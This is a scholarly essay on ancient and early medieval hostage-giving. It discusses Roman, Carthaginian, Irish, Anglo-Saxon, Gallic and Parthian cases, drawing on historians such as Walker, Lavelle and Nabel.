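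Roman law made giving hostages harder still. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, made it a capital crime to hand over a citizen to the enemy, so a trapped commander who gave hostages to save part of his army risked execution at home. Walker thinks this explains much of the stubborn and sometimes suicidal resistance of Roman generals. A citizen in enemy hands also lost his legal authority over his children until he returned, and Walker thinks hostages may have suffered the same loss unless the agreement protected them.

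The law may have helped Rome in negotiations, because an enemy knew that a Roman general had strong personal reasons to refuse. But it did not help an army that had no way out. In 321 BC the Samnites, a people of the southern Apennines, trapped a Roman force at the Caudine Forks pass. According to the Roman tradition, they took 600 members of the wealthy cavalry class as hostages and made the defeated soldiers walk under a yoke. Apart from that humiliation, Livy says, the terms they had proposed were equal for both sides.

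Livy insists that the Roman officers at the Caudine Forks had made only a *sponsio*, a personal guarantee that did not bind Rome until the people ratified it. This suited Rome, which is supposed to have repudiated the agreement afterwards. Livy also says that a full treaty, or *foedus*, would have needed no hostages because its oath bound the whole nation. Walker doubts that this was a general rule, because Livy himself uses *foedus* for four agreements with hostages, including the treaties of 189 and 188 BC. An earlier Roman historian called the Caudine hostages an *arrabo*, a non-returnable deposit, so he may have thought of them as a first payment.

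According to a shaky tradition, Rome broke the agreement it made at the Caudine Forks even though it had given 600 upper-class hostages. If the story is true, it would be strong evidence about how much Romans valued such pledges. But Walker calls a later episode the only historical case of Roman hostages under the Republic, which implies that she does not fully trust the story.

In 107 BC the Tigurini, a people allied with the Cimbri, destroyed much of a Roman army and killed its commander, Cassius Longinus. Gaius Popillius, the senior surviving officer, gave the Tigurini hostages and half the baggage so that the remaining troops could leave safely. A Roman court later convicted him, probably of treason. The sources do not record who the hostages were, how the Tigurini treated them or whether they came home.

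These defeats suggest that Roman pride alone does not explain one-way hostage giving, since Romans at an enemy's mercy also gave hostages and received none. Out of pride and under their law, the Romans could punish an officer who agreed to such terms, but this did not strengthen his position on the battlefield.

### Carthage in 149 BC

Walker thinks Rome returned the last hostages from the treaty of 201 BC in about 152 or 151 BC, as the 50 years of payments ended. Carthage had by then begun to resist Numidian attacks on its territory. Rome treated this as a reason for war, and by the time Carthage learned of the decision in 149 BC, a Roman fleet had already sailed. *Punic Wars 11-20*, from Appian's history, says Carthage had no ships, allies, mercenaries or food for a siege. Carthage sent envoys to Rome with full powers to accept any terms.

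The Roman Senate replied that Carthage would keep its freedom, its self-government and its African lands if it sent 300 children of its noblest families to the consuls in Sicily within 30 days and obeyed the consuls' other orders. Polybius, a Greek historian who lived through the war, records the same demand and says the hostages had to be sons of members of the Carthaginian senate or of another council called the Hundred. He adds that the envoys could not know what the other orders would be. When the envoys reported back, the citizens approved of their conduct but were greatly alarmed.

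Carthage handed over the children before the deadline. According to Appian, people were troubled that Rome had set no conditions for their return, though Walker warns that Appian may have added this detail for effect. In Appian's *Punic Wars*, the envoys remind the consuls that Rome had promised Carthage its freedom and its own laws in exchange for these hostages. Ancient historians often composed such speeches themselves, so the wording is not evidence of what anyone said, but the promise matches Appian's account of the Senate's terms.

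The consuls then demanded the city's weapons and, once they had them, ordered the Carthaginians to abandon the city and settle inland. Carthage refused and held out until 146 BC, when the Romans destroyed it. The 300 hostages spent the rest of their lives in honourable custody in Italy.

It was reasonable for Carthage to comply as long as a later war would be no worse than an immediate one, but each concession made a later war worse. In the earlier example, the weak side lost 20 by going to war and 5 by accepting the peace terms. A later attack added a loss of only 15, so accepting was never worse than fighting. If handing over its weapons raises the loss from that attack to 25, the weak side should accept only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 60 per cent (15/25). Carthage could not estimate that chance because the consuls announced their demands one at a time.

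The hostages did not make Carthage obey the final order either. The threat to 300 young men mattered little when obedience would end the city their families governed. Rome had used the hostages to secure disarmament, which made resistance much harder, and had given Carthage nothing that Rome would lose by breaking its promise.

### Givers without a remedy

Carthage was the largest victim of a hostage holder's bad faith, but Walker lists several others in a note to *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World*. Byzantium, Chios and the Spanish town of Cauca surrendered on terms and gave hostages, but in each case the side holding the hostages seized and looted the city. The Syrian ruler Tryphon captured the Jewish leader Jonathan Maccabaeus, accepted two of his children as hostages for his release, and then killed him. The accounts don't record what became of the hostages.

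Only one holder may have felt uneasy about keeping hostages while attacking the people who had given them. In 388 BC Dionysius I, the ruler of Syracuse, returned the hostages of Rhegium, a Greek city in southern Italy, before besieging it. He had provoked the quarrel by demanding supplies that he knew the city could hardly spare. In *The Termination of Hostageship*, Walker suggests less generous motives for the return, such as propaganda or a wish to give the besieged city more people to feed.

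Rome usually had some reason to keep its word, since treating one surrendered people mildly encouraged the next to surrender. Thijs notes that the Aetolians had high hopes of Roman good faith. Rome was less restrained when the Senate thought the stakes were high enough. Demetrius of Syria twice asked the Senate to release him, arguing that it was unjust to hold him as a hostage for his cousin, who was by then king. Walker thinks his case was sound and that the Senate refused because releasing him did not suit Roman interests. Demetrius eventually told people he was going hunting and escaped by ship.

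Better treaty terms did not necessarily protect the side that gave hostages. Around 154–152 BC, the small Greek town of Oropus gave hostages to Athens under an agreement that Athens would return them on demand if it broke any of the terms. When Athenian settlers harmed some of the townspeople, Oropus demanded its hostages back. Athens replied that it was not responsible for what the settlers had done, and kept the hostages. Oropus then bribed an official of the Achaean League, a federation of Greek cities, hoping the League would act against Athens.

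## Ireland and early England: hostages as proof of overlordship

In early medieval Ireland, having hostages was part of what made a man a king, whereas Roman generals paraded hostages to prove that they had won a war. Under a maxim in the law text *Recholl Breth*, a man was not a king if he had no hostages in fetters, received no royal tribute and collected no fines from people who broke his laws. Lavelle's *Perceiving and Personifying Status and Submission in Pre-Viking England* quotes the maxim and argues that English kings of the same period also valued hostages as evidence of rank.

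Ireland had many small kingdoms, each called a *tuath*, whose kings often acknowledged a stronger king as overlord but kept their own thrones. If hostages showed who was whose overlord, that would explain why they went one way. An overlord who sent his own son in return would have undone his claim to superiority. Greeks also connected hostages with rank. *The System of Hostage Regulations in Rome and the Greco-Roman World* cites the comic poet Antiphanes and the geographer Strabo, who both used sovereignty and hostageship as opposites.

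Displaying his rank, unlike deterring rebellion, also gave an overlord a reason to demand hostages from a king too weak to rebel, and to keep them where his guests could see them, although a locked room would have been safer.

### The hostages in the king's house

The Irish law tract *Críth Gablach*, from about 700, sets out the ranks of society and what each rank could expect from the others. A person's rank determined his honour-price, the compensation he was owed for a serious offence against him. The king of a single *tuath* had an honour-price of 30 chattels, the same as a master poet.

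The tract also describes the seating in the king's house. In Exploring Celtic Civ's adapted English translation of *Críth Gablach*, the king's bodyguards, envoys, guests, poets and lyre-players sit along the south side. Two armed men guard the door on the north side, and the king's free clients, who keep him company, sit next to them. The hostages are next, with only the king's adviser and his wife between them and the king. Forfeited hostages sit in fetters in the north-east of the house.

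Lavelle notes that this put the hostages almost opposite the poets and musicians, and speculates that performers may have used them as props. He is right more generally that a hostage showed the king's power best to people who knew who the hostage was, so the king had good reason to receive and keep hostages in front of witnesses.

Lavelle describes the hostages in fetters as lesser ones, whereas the translation calls them forfeited. If they were forfeited, somebody had broken a promise, and everyone at dinner could see the hostages fettered as a result. The translation's reading fits another passage in the tract, which lists forfeiting a hostage among seven things that damage a man's honour. The hostages "in fetters" in *Recholl Breth* may also have been forfeited. If so, a king needed to show both that people had submitted to him and that he could punish those who broke their word.

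### One word for hostages and clients

In early Ireland, a base client accepted livestock from a lord and owed him food and labour in return. The historian Thomas Charles-Edwards, whom Lavelle cites, noticed that Irish law used one word, *gíallnae*, for both this relationship and hostageship. On his reading, a king who gave hostages had much the same relationship to his overlord as a base client had to his lord.

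The two meanings can be hard to separate, as with the related word *géilsine*. Wiktionary defines it as service or vassalage, but translates it as "hostages" in a 12th-century chronicle's entry for 538. In that translation, Maine mac Cerbaill fell in battle defending the hostages of the Uí Maine, a people of Connacht. By the definition, he could equally have died in a fight over whom the Uí Maine were to serve.

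The shared vocabulary for hostages and subjection is good evidence that the Irish associated the two, but it doesn't show that marking rank was the original purpose of giving hostages. People could have named the relationship of subjection after the hostages who secured it. The Irish word for a hostage, *gíall*, resembles Old English *gīsl* and Welsh *gwystl*, and all three could also mean a surety or pledge more generally.

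### Kings and their hostages in legend

Irish storytellers measured a king's power by his hostages. The best-known example is Niall of the Nine Hostages, a legendary king of Ireland. In the prose explanation of his name in Meyer's *Orcuin Néill Nóigíallaig*, Niall had five hostages from Ireland and one each from Scotland, the Saxons, the Britons and the Franks. In the verses that follow, the five Irish hostages came one from each province, and the other four all came from Scotland. In both versions, the hostages showed how far Niall's rule extended.

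Another legendary king, Cormac, was supposed to have travelled round Ireland three times and brought back a hostage from every fortress. In a poem by Cuan O'Lochain, who died in 1024, he displays them at Tara and gives them the Mound of the Hostages there. Voices from the Dawn quotes the poem from a 19th-century study. The mound is a Neolithic tomb, far older than any Irish king whose name survives.

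The Celtic Literature Collective's *Lebor na gCert*, a translation of the medieval Book of Rights, gives two explanations of the name of Cashel, the seat of the kings of Munster. One derives it from a stone on which hostages used to be placed, the other from the rent that people brought to the king. Whether or not these etymologies are correct, they pair hostages with payments to the king, as *Recholl Breth* does. The book also lists stipends that other kings received from the king of Cashel. An overlord could therefore give his subject kings something in return for their submission without giving them hostages.

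These legends do not go as far as the rule in *Recholl Breth* that a man without hostages was no king. They show what later audiences expected of a great king, but they are poor evidence for what early kings did.

The tenth-century king Muircheartach seems to have tried to meet that expectation. In Library Ireland's *The Circuit of Ireland*, a popular history, he marches round the country with a thousand men and seizes the Danish chief Sitric and the king of Leinster. The men of Munster give up their king, whom Muircheartach fetters, but he leaves Conchobhar of Connacht unbound. He takes them all home and feasts them for five months. Sitric and the king of Leinster were captives by the narrow definition, but Muircheartach treated the whole group as trophies and used fetters to distinguish between them.

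### Ecgfrith at the Mercian court

In 655 Ecgfrith, a son of King Oswiu of Northumbria, was a hostage at the court of Queen Cynewise of Mercia, in the English midlands. Her husband, the pagan king Penda, was at war with Oswiu. Bede, a Northumbrian monk who finished his history of the English church in 731, says that Penda attacked Oswiu savagely, refused his offers of tribute and brought thirty commanders against him. Oswiu defeated and killed Penda at the battle of the Winwæd.

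Lavelle sees Ecgfrith's presence in Mercia as a sign that Penda had been Oswiu's superior. The historian Damian Tyler thinks Penda may have regularly taken hostages from the kings under him, and Lavelle thinks he probably did. Bede names only this one hostage, though, and does not record when Oswiu gave him or what promise he was meant to guarantee. Cynewise may have received Ecgfrith in her own right, since he was at her court rather than Penda's.

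Bede mentions that Oswiu's son was a hostage among the Mercians, but he mentions no Mercian hostages in Northumbria. Lavelle nevertheless thinks an exchange plausible if the two kingdoms had been at peace before Penda attacked. Bede's silence is weak evidence against this, because he wanted to show how heavily the odds were against Oswiu and so had reason to leave out any Mercian hostages Oswiu held. But there is no positive evidence for an exchange, and Penda's superior position makes one-way giving more likely.

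Penda's daughter Cyneburh had married Ealhfrith, another of Oswiu's sons, before the battle. She was not a hostage, but Penda had a reason to care how Oswiu's family treated her, so the relationship was less one-sided than Ecgfrith's position alone suggests.

### Lavelle and Kosto on threat and rank

In a 2006 article on English hostages from the ninth to the eleventh century, Lavelle stressed the underlying threat of violence. His later chapter, on the centuries before the Viking invasions, stresses rank. The emphasis differs partly because the two works cover different periods. Lavelle thinks hostages may have been especially practical between the Vikings and the English, who had different expectations of each other. He also warns against dismissing the practical uses of earlier hostages.

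Lavelle's English evidence is thin. He found four references to hostages before the ninth century and thinks that three of them, including Bede's account of Ecgfrith, reflect the holder's rank. Another is on the Franks Casket, a carved box from eighth-century Northumbria that shows the Roman capture of Jerusalem in AD 70. The word *gisl* ("hostage") appears in runes beside a group of captives. The Jewish historian Josephus's account of the city's fall mentions captives kept for the Roman triumph, but no hostages. Lavelle infers that Northumbrians understood a conquest more easily if the conqueror received hostages.

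The third is an Anglo-Saxon Chronicle entry for 757 about the death of Cynewulf, king of the West Saxons. All the men with him died fighting except a British hostage, who was badly wounded. Lavelle suggests that the hostage reminded readers of Cynewulf's many battles against the Britons. But a hostage who fights for his holder is a stock figure in early medieval stories, so the detail may be a literary invention.

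The exception is a letter of 704 or 705 from Wealdhere, bishop of London, who was trying to make peace between the East Saxons and the West Saxons. He wrote that he could not become "as it were, a hostage of peace" without much more contact with them. The phrase was probably figurative, but it described someone who stood between two sides, neither of which was necessarily the other's overlord.

Kosto's *Hostages in the Middle Ages* also emphasizes social relationships in the early Middle Ages. It links the hostages of that period to elite kinship and alliance, and describes more varied uses of hostages from the 11th century. But Kosto still bases the guarantee on the threat to the hostage's life. He also found that the Franks went from receiving hostages to giving them to Vikings after 840. A theory based on rank and one based on bargaining power would both predict that reversal.

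### What a sign of rank had to cost

A hostage could show submission only if giving him was a sacrifice, since even an equal might, as a courtesy, send someone he would never miss. According to Story Archaeology, a specialist blog on Irish legend, only kings held a *gíall* (hostage), who was a person of high standing, often the son of a nobleman from an allied kingdom.

Fostering was a gentler option for kings who only wanted a visible tie between two families. Bennett and Weikert describe it as a social contract in which one family raised another's son to strengthen an alliance. A foster-son could sit near the king just as a hostage did, but the giver of a hostage could forfeit him by breaking a promise.

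A man who broke a promise could lose rank. Under *Críth Gablach*, a man who forfeited his hostage lost some of his honour, and with it his full honour-price. The tract compares the remedy to washing, where the soap stands for confessing and promising not to do it again, the water for paying compensation, and the towel for doing penance. The historian Bart Jaski, cited in Lavelle, adds that a person given as surety for tribute might lose his own honour-price instead of his life.

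The risk of disgrace helps to explain how hostages could secure promises even though holders rarely killed them. In the earlier example, a one-in-ten chance of losing a hostage valued at 14 added only 1.4 to the giver's expected loss from a breach. If the breach also carried a 90 per cent chance of disgrace, which the giver counted as a loss of 5, that would add 4.5, about three times as much.

Disgrace works as a penalty only among people who can agree on what is disgraceful and on whether someone has broken a promise. Irish law offered some help with this even across borders. *The early Irish hostage surety and inter-territorial alliances* (Bemmer 2015) examines treaty law that allowed appointed enforcers from both sides to work together to obtain redress. The treaties used a hostage-surety, or *aitire*, who normally kept his freedom but became a captive if the person he guaranteed defaulted.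 Although Irish society cared a great deal about honour, the system still involved violence. If nobody ransomed the *aitire*, his captor could legally kill him, blind him or sell him into slavery, as Story Archaeology explains.

Ecgfrith was not harmed when his father, Oswiu, fought Mercia. This could suggest that he was only a sign of rank, but Lavelle considers several other explanations. Ecgfrith may have been too politically valuable to harm, or the family ties between the two sides may have protected him. Oswiu's nephew Æthelwald was on Penda's side, which complicated matters further. Penda may also have died before he could order any harm to Ecgfrith, or the queen's court may have been too far away for an order to arrive in time.

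Lavelle also refers to Oswiu's apparent breach of the agreement, but in Bede's account Penda was the attacker and refused the tribute that might have ended the war, so the Mercians may have had no breach to punish. Lavelle thinks Penda's refusal may also have let Ecgfrith keep his social standing. For Oswiu, as for Carthage in 149 BC, a threat to the hostages mattered less once submission no longer offered safety. After the battle, anyone in Mercia who harmed Ecgfrith would have had to face his victorious father.

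Ecgfrith's survival is therefore poor evidence of what Penda would have done to him after a Mercian victory. His time as a hostage does not seem to have damaged his rank for long, since he became king of Northumbria in 670.

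## Alliances against Rome: exchanges between rough equals

Conquerors and overlords took hostages without giving any, but a ruler who wanted help against a stronger enemy usually had to offer his ally security in return. Walker's *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World* describes six historical exchanges of hostages. One, in 173 BC, was an attempt to settle a quarrel between creditors and debtors inside the Aetolian League. In each of the other five, at least one party was at war with Rome or soon would be, and Rome was the stronger outside power. Rome itself refused to exchange hostages.

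### Perseus and Genthius in 168 BC

Perseus, king of Macedon, was already at war with Rome when he sought an alliance with Genthius, king of the Illyrians to his north-west. Genthius was willing to fight but wanted money, and Perseus sent him three embassies without offering any. Perseus agreed to pay only after the Romans had broken through the mountain passes into Macedonia.

Polybius describes the agreement in more detail than any other ancient exchange of hostages. Livy gives much the same account in *The History of Rome*. The two kings proceeded in this order:

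1. Perseus's envoy Hippias settled the terms. Perseus would pay 300 talents of silver, and each king would swear an oath and give hostages to the other.
2. Genthius swore his oath before Pantauchus, another of Perseus's envoys.
3. Genthius sent his hostages to Macedonia. Pantauchus had chosen them and had their names written into the treaty. An Illyrian envoy, Olympion, went with them to receive Perseus's oath and hostages, and other agents went to collect the money.
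4. Perseus met the party at Dium, in Macedonia, and swore his oath in front of his whole cavalry.
5. Perseus took the Illyrian hostages and handed his own to Olympion.
6. Perseus sent Genthius's agents to the royal treasury at Pella for the silver.

Perseus and Genthius could each choose the hostages they received, so the terms were even, but Perseus was stronger. Plutarch, in *Life of Aemilius Paulus, 13*, gives him 4,000 horsemen and nearly 40,000 heavy infantry, while Livy puts Genthius's whole force at 15,000. Genthius still obtained hostages and a promise of silver because he could stay out of the war and Perseus badly needed him in it. The terms depended more on what each king could expect without an agreement than on the size of his army.

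### How Perseus kept the silver

At Pella, Perseus let the Illyrian agents put their seals on the money. According to Livy, he then sent ten talents ahead for Pantauchus to give to Genthius at once. Perseus's own men carried the rest, with orders to travel slowly and wait at the frontier. Pantauchus, who had stayed with Genthius, kept urging him to do something hostile to Rome, and Genthius imprisoned two Roman envoys. Perseus concluded that Genthius now had to fight whether or not he received the rest of the money, and called back the other 290 talents.

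Plutarch wrote that Genthius had already given "a lasting earnest of his hatred" (an earnest is a payment that seals a bargain). The arrest committed him to the war more firmly than his hostages did, because he could not undo it.

Appian also reports, in *The Roman History*, that Genthius received only part of the money. These later accounts may all rely on Polybius, whose version of the episode is lost but who refers elsewhere to Perseus's treatment of Genthius as another example of the king's avarice. Polybius plainly despised Perseus, so his explanation of the motive is less secure than the fact that Perseus did not pay in full.

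The Roman commander Anicius marched on Genthius's stronghold at Scodra. Livy thinks the attack would have failed if the defenders had stayed behind their walls, but they came out to fight and lost more than 200 men in the crush at the gate. Genthius asked for a truce, waited in vain for reinforcements and surrendered. The campaign took less than a month, and news that it had begun reached Rome only after news of the victory.

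### What the order of steps protected

The order of the exchange protected both kings fairly well up to the meeting at Dium. Genthius took the first risk, since his hostages entered Macedonia before he had received any, but Olympion was there to take the Macedonian hostages in front of witnesses. Perseus released no silver until he held the Illyrian hostages. Genthius also told his envoys to Rhodes, whose fleet both kings wanted on their side, to wait until they had Perseus's oath and hostages and had settled the payment.

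The arrangement was weakest during the journey from Pella, because the seals would have shown whether anyone had opened the bags but could not stop Perseus's men from turning back. Genthius needed the silver to arrive before he did anything irreversible. Until he arrested the envoys, he could have answered a missed payment by staying neutral, and that threat was probably worth more to him than the hostages.

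In principle the Macedonian hostages should have covered this gap. Neither Polybius nor Livy mentions any attempt to use them, and Genthius may not have learned in time that the silver shipment had turned back. He also had reasons to leave them alone, because Perseus held Illyrian hostages in return and Genthius, having just provoked Rome, could hardly risk losing his only powerful ally.

The choice of hostages was another weakness. According to Polybius, the noblest were Limnaeus, son of Polemocrates, and Balacrus, son of Pantauchus. Pantauchus had a strong reason to deal honestly with Genthius because his son was a hostage, but Perseus controlled the silver, and if he broke his promise, one of his courtiers would lose a son. Genthius had the right to name the hostages, but Polybius does not record whether he asked for a member of the royal family.

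Others who bargained with Perseus were more careful. Eumenes, king of Pergamum and officially Rome's ally, secretly offered to arrange a peace for 1,500 talents and to give hostages for his promise. The two kings soon agreed that the hostages should live in Crete. But Perseus would not hand over the money until Eumenes had done his part, and offered only to deposit it in a temple on Samothrace. Since Perseus ruled the island, Eumenes saw that the money would be no safer there than at Pella, and the deal collapsed. A Gallic army that had come to fight for Perseus refused to go any further without its gold and hostages, and went home when he would not pay. Eumenes and the Gauls gained nothing from Perseus, but unlike Genthius, they had not started a war on the promise of payment.

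### The young man from Asculum

Perseus wanted people to see his exchange, and he thought the sight of it would encourage his cavalry. News that Genthius had changed sides helped Perseus's supporters win a vote in Rhodes, but it also reached Appius Claudius, the Roman commander nearest to Illyria, who decided to attack.

Rome's Italian allies had much more to lose from discovery in 91 BC. They had fought in Rome's wars without receiving Roman citizenship, and the tribune Drusus, who had been working for their political advancement, had just been murdered. Appian writes in *Civil Wars* that they then decided to revolt, sent envoys to one another in secret, formed a league and exchanged hostages. The Romans, distracted by political trials, noticed nothing for a long time. When rumours reached them, they sent men to enquire quietly in the towns they knew best.

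One of these men saw a youth from Asculum, a town near the Adriatic coast, on his way to another town as a hostage. He told Servilius, the Roman governor of the district, who hurried to Asculum and threatened the people there during a festival. They assumed he had discovered the plot, so they killed him, his deputy and every other Roman in the town. Neighbouring peoples then rose as well, beginning the Social War, named from *socii*, the Latin for allies. The surviving summary of Livy's *The History of Rome, Book LXXII* likewise places Servilius's murder at Asculum and the start of the war among the Picentes, in whose territory the town lay.

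The allies had already decided to revolt, but the discovery determined where and when the fighting began. It also gave the people of Asculum a reason to strike first, because they expected Servilius to act against them if they let him leave.

A large alliance is especially hard to hide if its members exchange hostages. Appian names 12 peoples among the rebels but does not explain how they shared out their hostages. If each had sent one hostage to every other, 132 people would have had to travel, compared with 11 if the rest had each sent one to a common leader. If each journey had a 1 per cent chance of attracting a Roman agent's attention, the chance of discovery would be about 73 per cent in the first arrangement and 10 per cent in the second. The allies may have used far fewer than 132 hostages, but they would still have needed more journeys if every people both gave and received hostages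 than if all the others gave them to a single holder.

Neighbouring towns probably knew each other's leading families, which gave them an advantage over strangers. During the war, the Italian commander Pompaedius pretended to desert to the Roman general Caepio and gave him as a pledge two slave babies, dressed as free-born children, whom he passed off as his own sons. Caepio believed him, followed him into an ambush and died there with most of his men.

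### The Helvetii and the Sequani in 58 BC

The Helvetii wanted permission to cross Sequanian land; the two peoples were not planning a revolt. When the Helvetii could not get permission themselves, they turned to Dumnorix, a nobleman of the Aedui, another Gallic people. According to *Gallic War*, he had married the daughter of the Helvetian leader Orgetorix and was popular and influential among the Sequani. Caesar adds that Dumnorix wanted power and liked to have as many peoples as possible in his debt.

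Dumnorix arranged the exchange of hostages, which secured safe passage for the Helvetii and their good behaviour towards the Sequani. Throughout the march, the Sequani could trap the Helvetii or be plundered by them. Neither side could complete its part first and then rely on hostages from the other, so one-way giving would have left one of them unprotected.

The agreement seems to have held. According to *Gallic War*, when Caesar listed his grievances to the Helvetian envoys, he accused the Helvetii of harming the Aedui and the Ambarri but did not mention the Sequani. He was looking for reasons to fight, so he would probably have cited any damage to Sequanian land as well.

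In *Gallic War*, Caesar nevertheless counts the exchange among his grounds for punishing Dumnorix, and complains that Dumnorix arranged it without permission from Caesar or from his own people, who did not know about it. Walker takes Caesar's suspicion as a sign that Romans regarded such agreements as potential threats, however harmless the stated purpose. She also calls this one the pretext for Caesar's involvement outside his province. That somewhat overstates the hostages' importance, since Caesar also complained that the Helvetii had tried to force a way through Roman territory. But he did see danger in an agreement whose stated terms concerned only a safe journey.

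He had reason to be suspicious. An outsider can see that two peoples have exchanged hostages more easily than he can learn what they have promised, and hostages could secure either safe passage or a joint attack. A power that benefits from its neighbours' distrust of each other also loses something when they overcome it, even if their first agreement is harmless. Caesar had similar worries in the winter of 54–53 BC, when the Treveri of northern Gaul promised money to some German peoples and gave them hostages as security. He took the pact as one of several signs that his enemies were preparing for war on all sides.

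### The oath of the Carnutes in 52 BC

By 52 BC some Gallic leaders had concluded that they could not risk exchanging hostages. They met in woods and other remote places to plan a rising that depended on cutting Caesar off from his legions before he heard of it. The Carnutes offered to start the war but feared that the others would then desert them, much the same danger that Genthius had overlooked.

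The Carnutes asked the other Gauls for an oath instead of hostages. The Gauls brought their military standards together for the oath, which was their most solemn ceremony. In the translation in *De Bello Gallico Book 7 (1–22)*, the Carnutes explain that they could not secure themselves with hostages "lest the matter be revealed". In a 19th-century translation of *Gallic War*, hostages would have been a precaution against anyone revealing the plan. Even on that reading, the Carnutes could not exchange hostages "at present", and the need for secrecy is the obvious explanation.

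An oath gave the Carnutes nothing they could use against a deserter, but nobody had to send a son to another town, and the participants could swear it at a meeting they were already holding in secret. The Carnutes therefore accepted weaker security in return for a better chance of surprise. The case of the hostage from Asculum suggests that they judged the risk correctly.

### Why the alliances failed

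In these three exchanges, only Perseus is known to have cheated a partner with whom he had exchanged hostages, by withholding a payment. One breach in three is not unusual by the standard of one-way giving. At the rates of revolt in Walker's *Conclusion*, the chance of at least one breach in three would be about 41 per cent for antiquity as a whole and 61 per cent for Caesar's Gaul. Three cases are too few to show that exchanges were less reliable than one-way giving, particularly since withholding a payment is not the same kind of breach as a revolt.

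Rome's strength explains the defeats better. Genthius lost within a month, so the missing silver would have had little time to help him. The Italians' common army had about 100,000 men, and Appian says that Rome sent out as many. The Italians won several battles and killed a consul in the first year of the war. They had exchanged hostages with one another, just as Perseus and Genthius had, but they held out far longer because they were a much closer match for Rome. Rome eventually won, partly by granting Italians the citizenship they had wanted.

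The exchanges contributed to some of the allies' problems. Moving hostages exposed the Italian plan, and Caesar used the hostage agreement between the Helvetii and the Sequani against the man who had arranged it. But a youth sent from Asculum under a one-way agreement would have been just as easy to recognise. One-way giving was safer mainly when the holder was a power like Rome, which had no need to hide its hostages from anyone stronger.

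The later course of the Gallic revolt also counts against blaming reciprocity. During 52 BC the Aedui gained control of hostages from other Gallic peoples, and Walker notes that those peoples then joined Vercingetorix, the leader of the revolt. These hostages put pressure in only one direction and brought him allies whom an oath alone might not have held, but Caesar still defeated him before the end of the year.

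## Rome with Parthia and Persia: hostages between empires

Rome defeated Perseus, the Gauls and its own Italian allies, but it never subdued the empire on its eastern frontier. The Arsacid dynasty of Parthia ruled that empire until the AD 220s, when the Sasanian dynasty of Persia overthrew it. In 53 BC the Roman general Crassus invaded Parthia with about seven legions and died in a heavy defeat at Carrhae. According to the historian Jason Schlude, the Parthians then invaded the Roman East several times, and Antony attacked Parthia in turn. Under Augustus, the two powers negotiated and did not fight each other directly.

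Around 10 BC the Parthian king Phraates IV sent four of his sons to live in Rome, and the ancient accounts mention no Romans going to Parthia in return. In AD 363 the Roman emperor Jovian and the Persian king Shapur II exchanged hostages, even though Jovian's army was starving.

### The sons of Phraates IV

Phraates delivered his sons, two of their wives and four of their children to Titius, the Roman governor of Syria. In *The Termination of Hostageship*, Walker compares the wording of the ancient authors, who agreed that the princes had gone to Rome but described the transfer differently.

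| Ancient author | Term for the princes | Reason for sending them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Augustus, in the *Res Gestae*, his record of his own achievements | Pledges (*pignora*) | Phraates wanted Rome's friendship |
| Strabo, a geographer of the same period | Hostages | Phraates feared plots, which could succeed only with an Arsacid prince |
| Josephus, late first century AD | Hostages | Phraates wanted the throne for his son by an Italian slave |
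| Tacitus, early second century AD | Hostage (of one son, Vonones) | Phraates wanted to strengthen the friendship, but distrusted his own people more than he feared Rome |

Augustus is the only one of the four who avoids the word "hostage". He admits that Rome had not defeated Phraates in war, but still presents him as the one seeking friendship, by pledging his children.

The other three mention danger at home, which Phraates's career makes plausible. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Phraates IV*, ancient authors accused him of murdering his father, a son and thirty brothers, though Dio Cassius denied that he had killed his father. The slave's son did later become king, which Walker counts in favour of Josephus's explanation. But a king with that reputation could have killed his unwanted sons. Sending them abroad kept them alive and away from plotters, so he may have wanted to protect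 them as well as himself.

### Hostages or guests

Walker thinks the princes were probably guests rather than formal hostages. Only Orosius, who wrote about four centuries later, mentions a treaty. The friendship that Augustus and Strabo describe may have been only a private understanding between the two rulers to stop fighting. She also doubts that Phraates would have given up his legal claim to his sons unless forced, and the two powers seem to have negotiated as equals at that time.

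Thijs also denies that the princes were real hostages, because their father sent them voluntarily. This is a weaker reason, since by Thijs's own definition the giver of an *obses* always handed him over voluntarily, under an agreement. The princes are not known to have guaranteed any promise. None of the four authors in the table names a specific undertaking by Phraates, or a penalty that his sons would suffer if he broke it.

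If we accept Walker's argument that the princes were not hostages because equals did not give hostages one way, we cannot then use them as evidence that equals avoided one-way giving. The missing treaty is a better argument that they were not hostages, because it does not depend on which empire was stronger.

### What each side could tell its own people

Romans had little reason to insist on the legal distinction. The princes lived like royalty at public expense, and an inscription records that two of them died in Rome. Augustus once seated them at the games in the second row, above his own seat. Walker regards this as an honour that also showed the crowd the first Parthians to depend on Augustus.

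Edward Dąbrowa (2025) reviews a recent book about the Parthian princes sent to Rome in *Jake Nabel*. He finds that almost all Roman authors followed Augustus's propaganda and treated the princes' arrival as proof of Parthia's submission. Augustus therefore gained, without winning a war, much the same prestige as a general who paraded hostages in a triumph.

Nabel (2025), in *The Arsacids of Rome*, draws on Iranian and Armenian sources to argue that the Parthians would have seen the princes Phraates sent to Rome as the emperor's foster-children. In this form of fosterage, Dąbrowa explains, a stronger ruler entrusted his sons to a weaker one. Phraates could therefore present the transfer to his court as evidence that Parthia was superior.

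Nabel calls this a "pragmatic misunderstanding" because each ruler could use his own interpretation at home without having to persuade the other to accept it. Augustus and Phraates could both claim the higher rank because they had separate audiences with different customs, whereas an Irish overlord displayed his hostages to guests who all knew what a hostage meant.

Dąbrowa finds fosterage a convincing explanation of what Phraates intended. But the Parthians also knew that weaker rulers gave hostages to stronger ones, since they had held Tigranes, the future king of Armenia. *Meaning and Purpose of Hostageship in the Greco-Roman World* also cites Josephus's report that Parthians called hostageship slavery and thought it disgraced anyone who had experienced it. Josephus was explaining why they rejected Vonones after he came back from Rome to be king. Vonones's opponents had an obvious reason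 to use the insult, so it may not have been the general view, but at least some Parthians were willing to describe the princes as the Romans did.

### The threat to send a prince home

The princes gave Rome influence over Parthia mainly because Rome could release them. Phraates had a recent example of this in neighbouring Armenia. After Antony's death, the future emperor Augustus refused to return the brothers of the Armenian king Artaxes, because Artaxes had executed Romans left in his country. When Artaxes lost his throne in 20 BC, Rome helped install one of those brothers as king.

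Parthian nobles later asked Rome several times for a king from Phraates's family. Four of the eight sons and grandsons he had sent there returned as kings or claimants, but they did not establish themselves securely. In *Historical and Legendary Hostages*, Walker attributes such failures to the princes' long residence in Rome and unfamiliarity with their own culture. According to Dąbrowa, Nabel considers this explanation a literary cliché and points out that the princes who took the throne issued coins much like their ancestors'.

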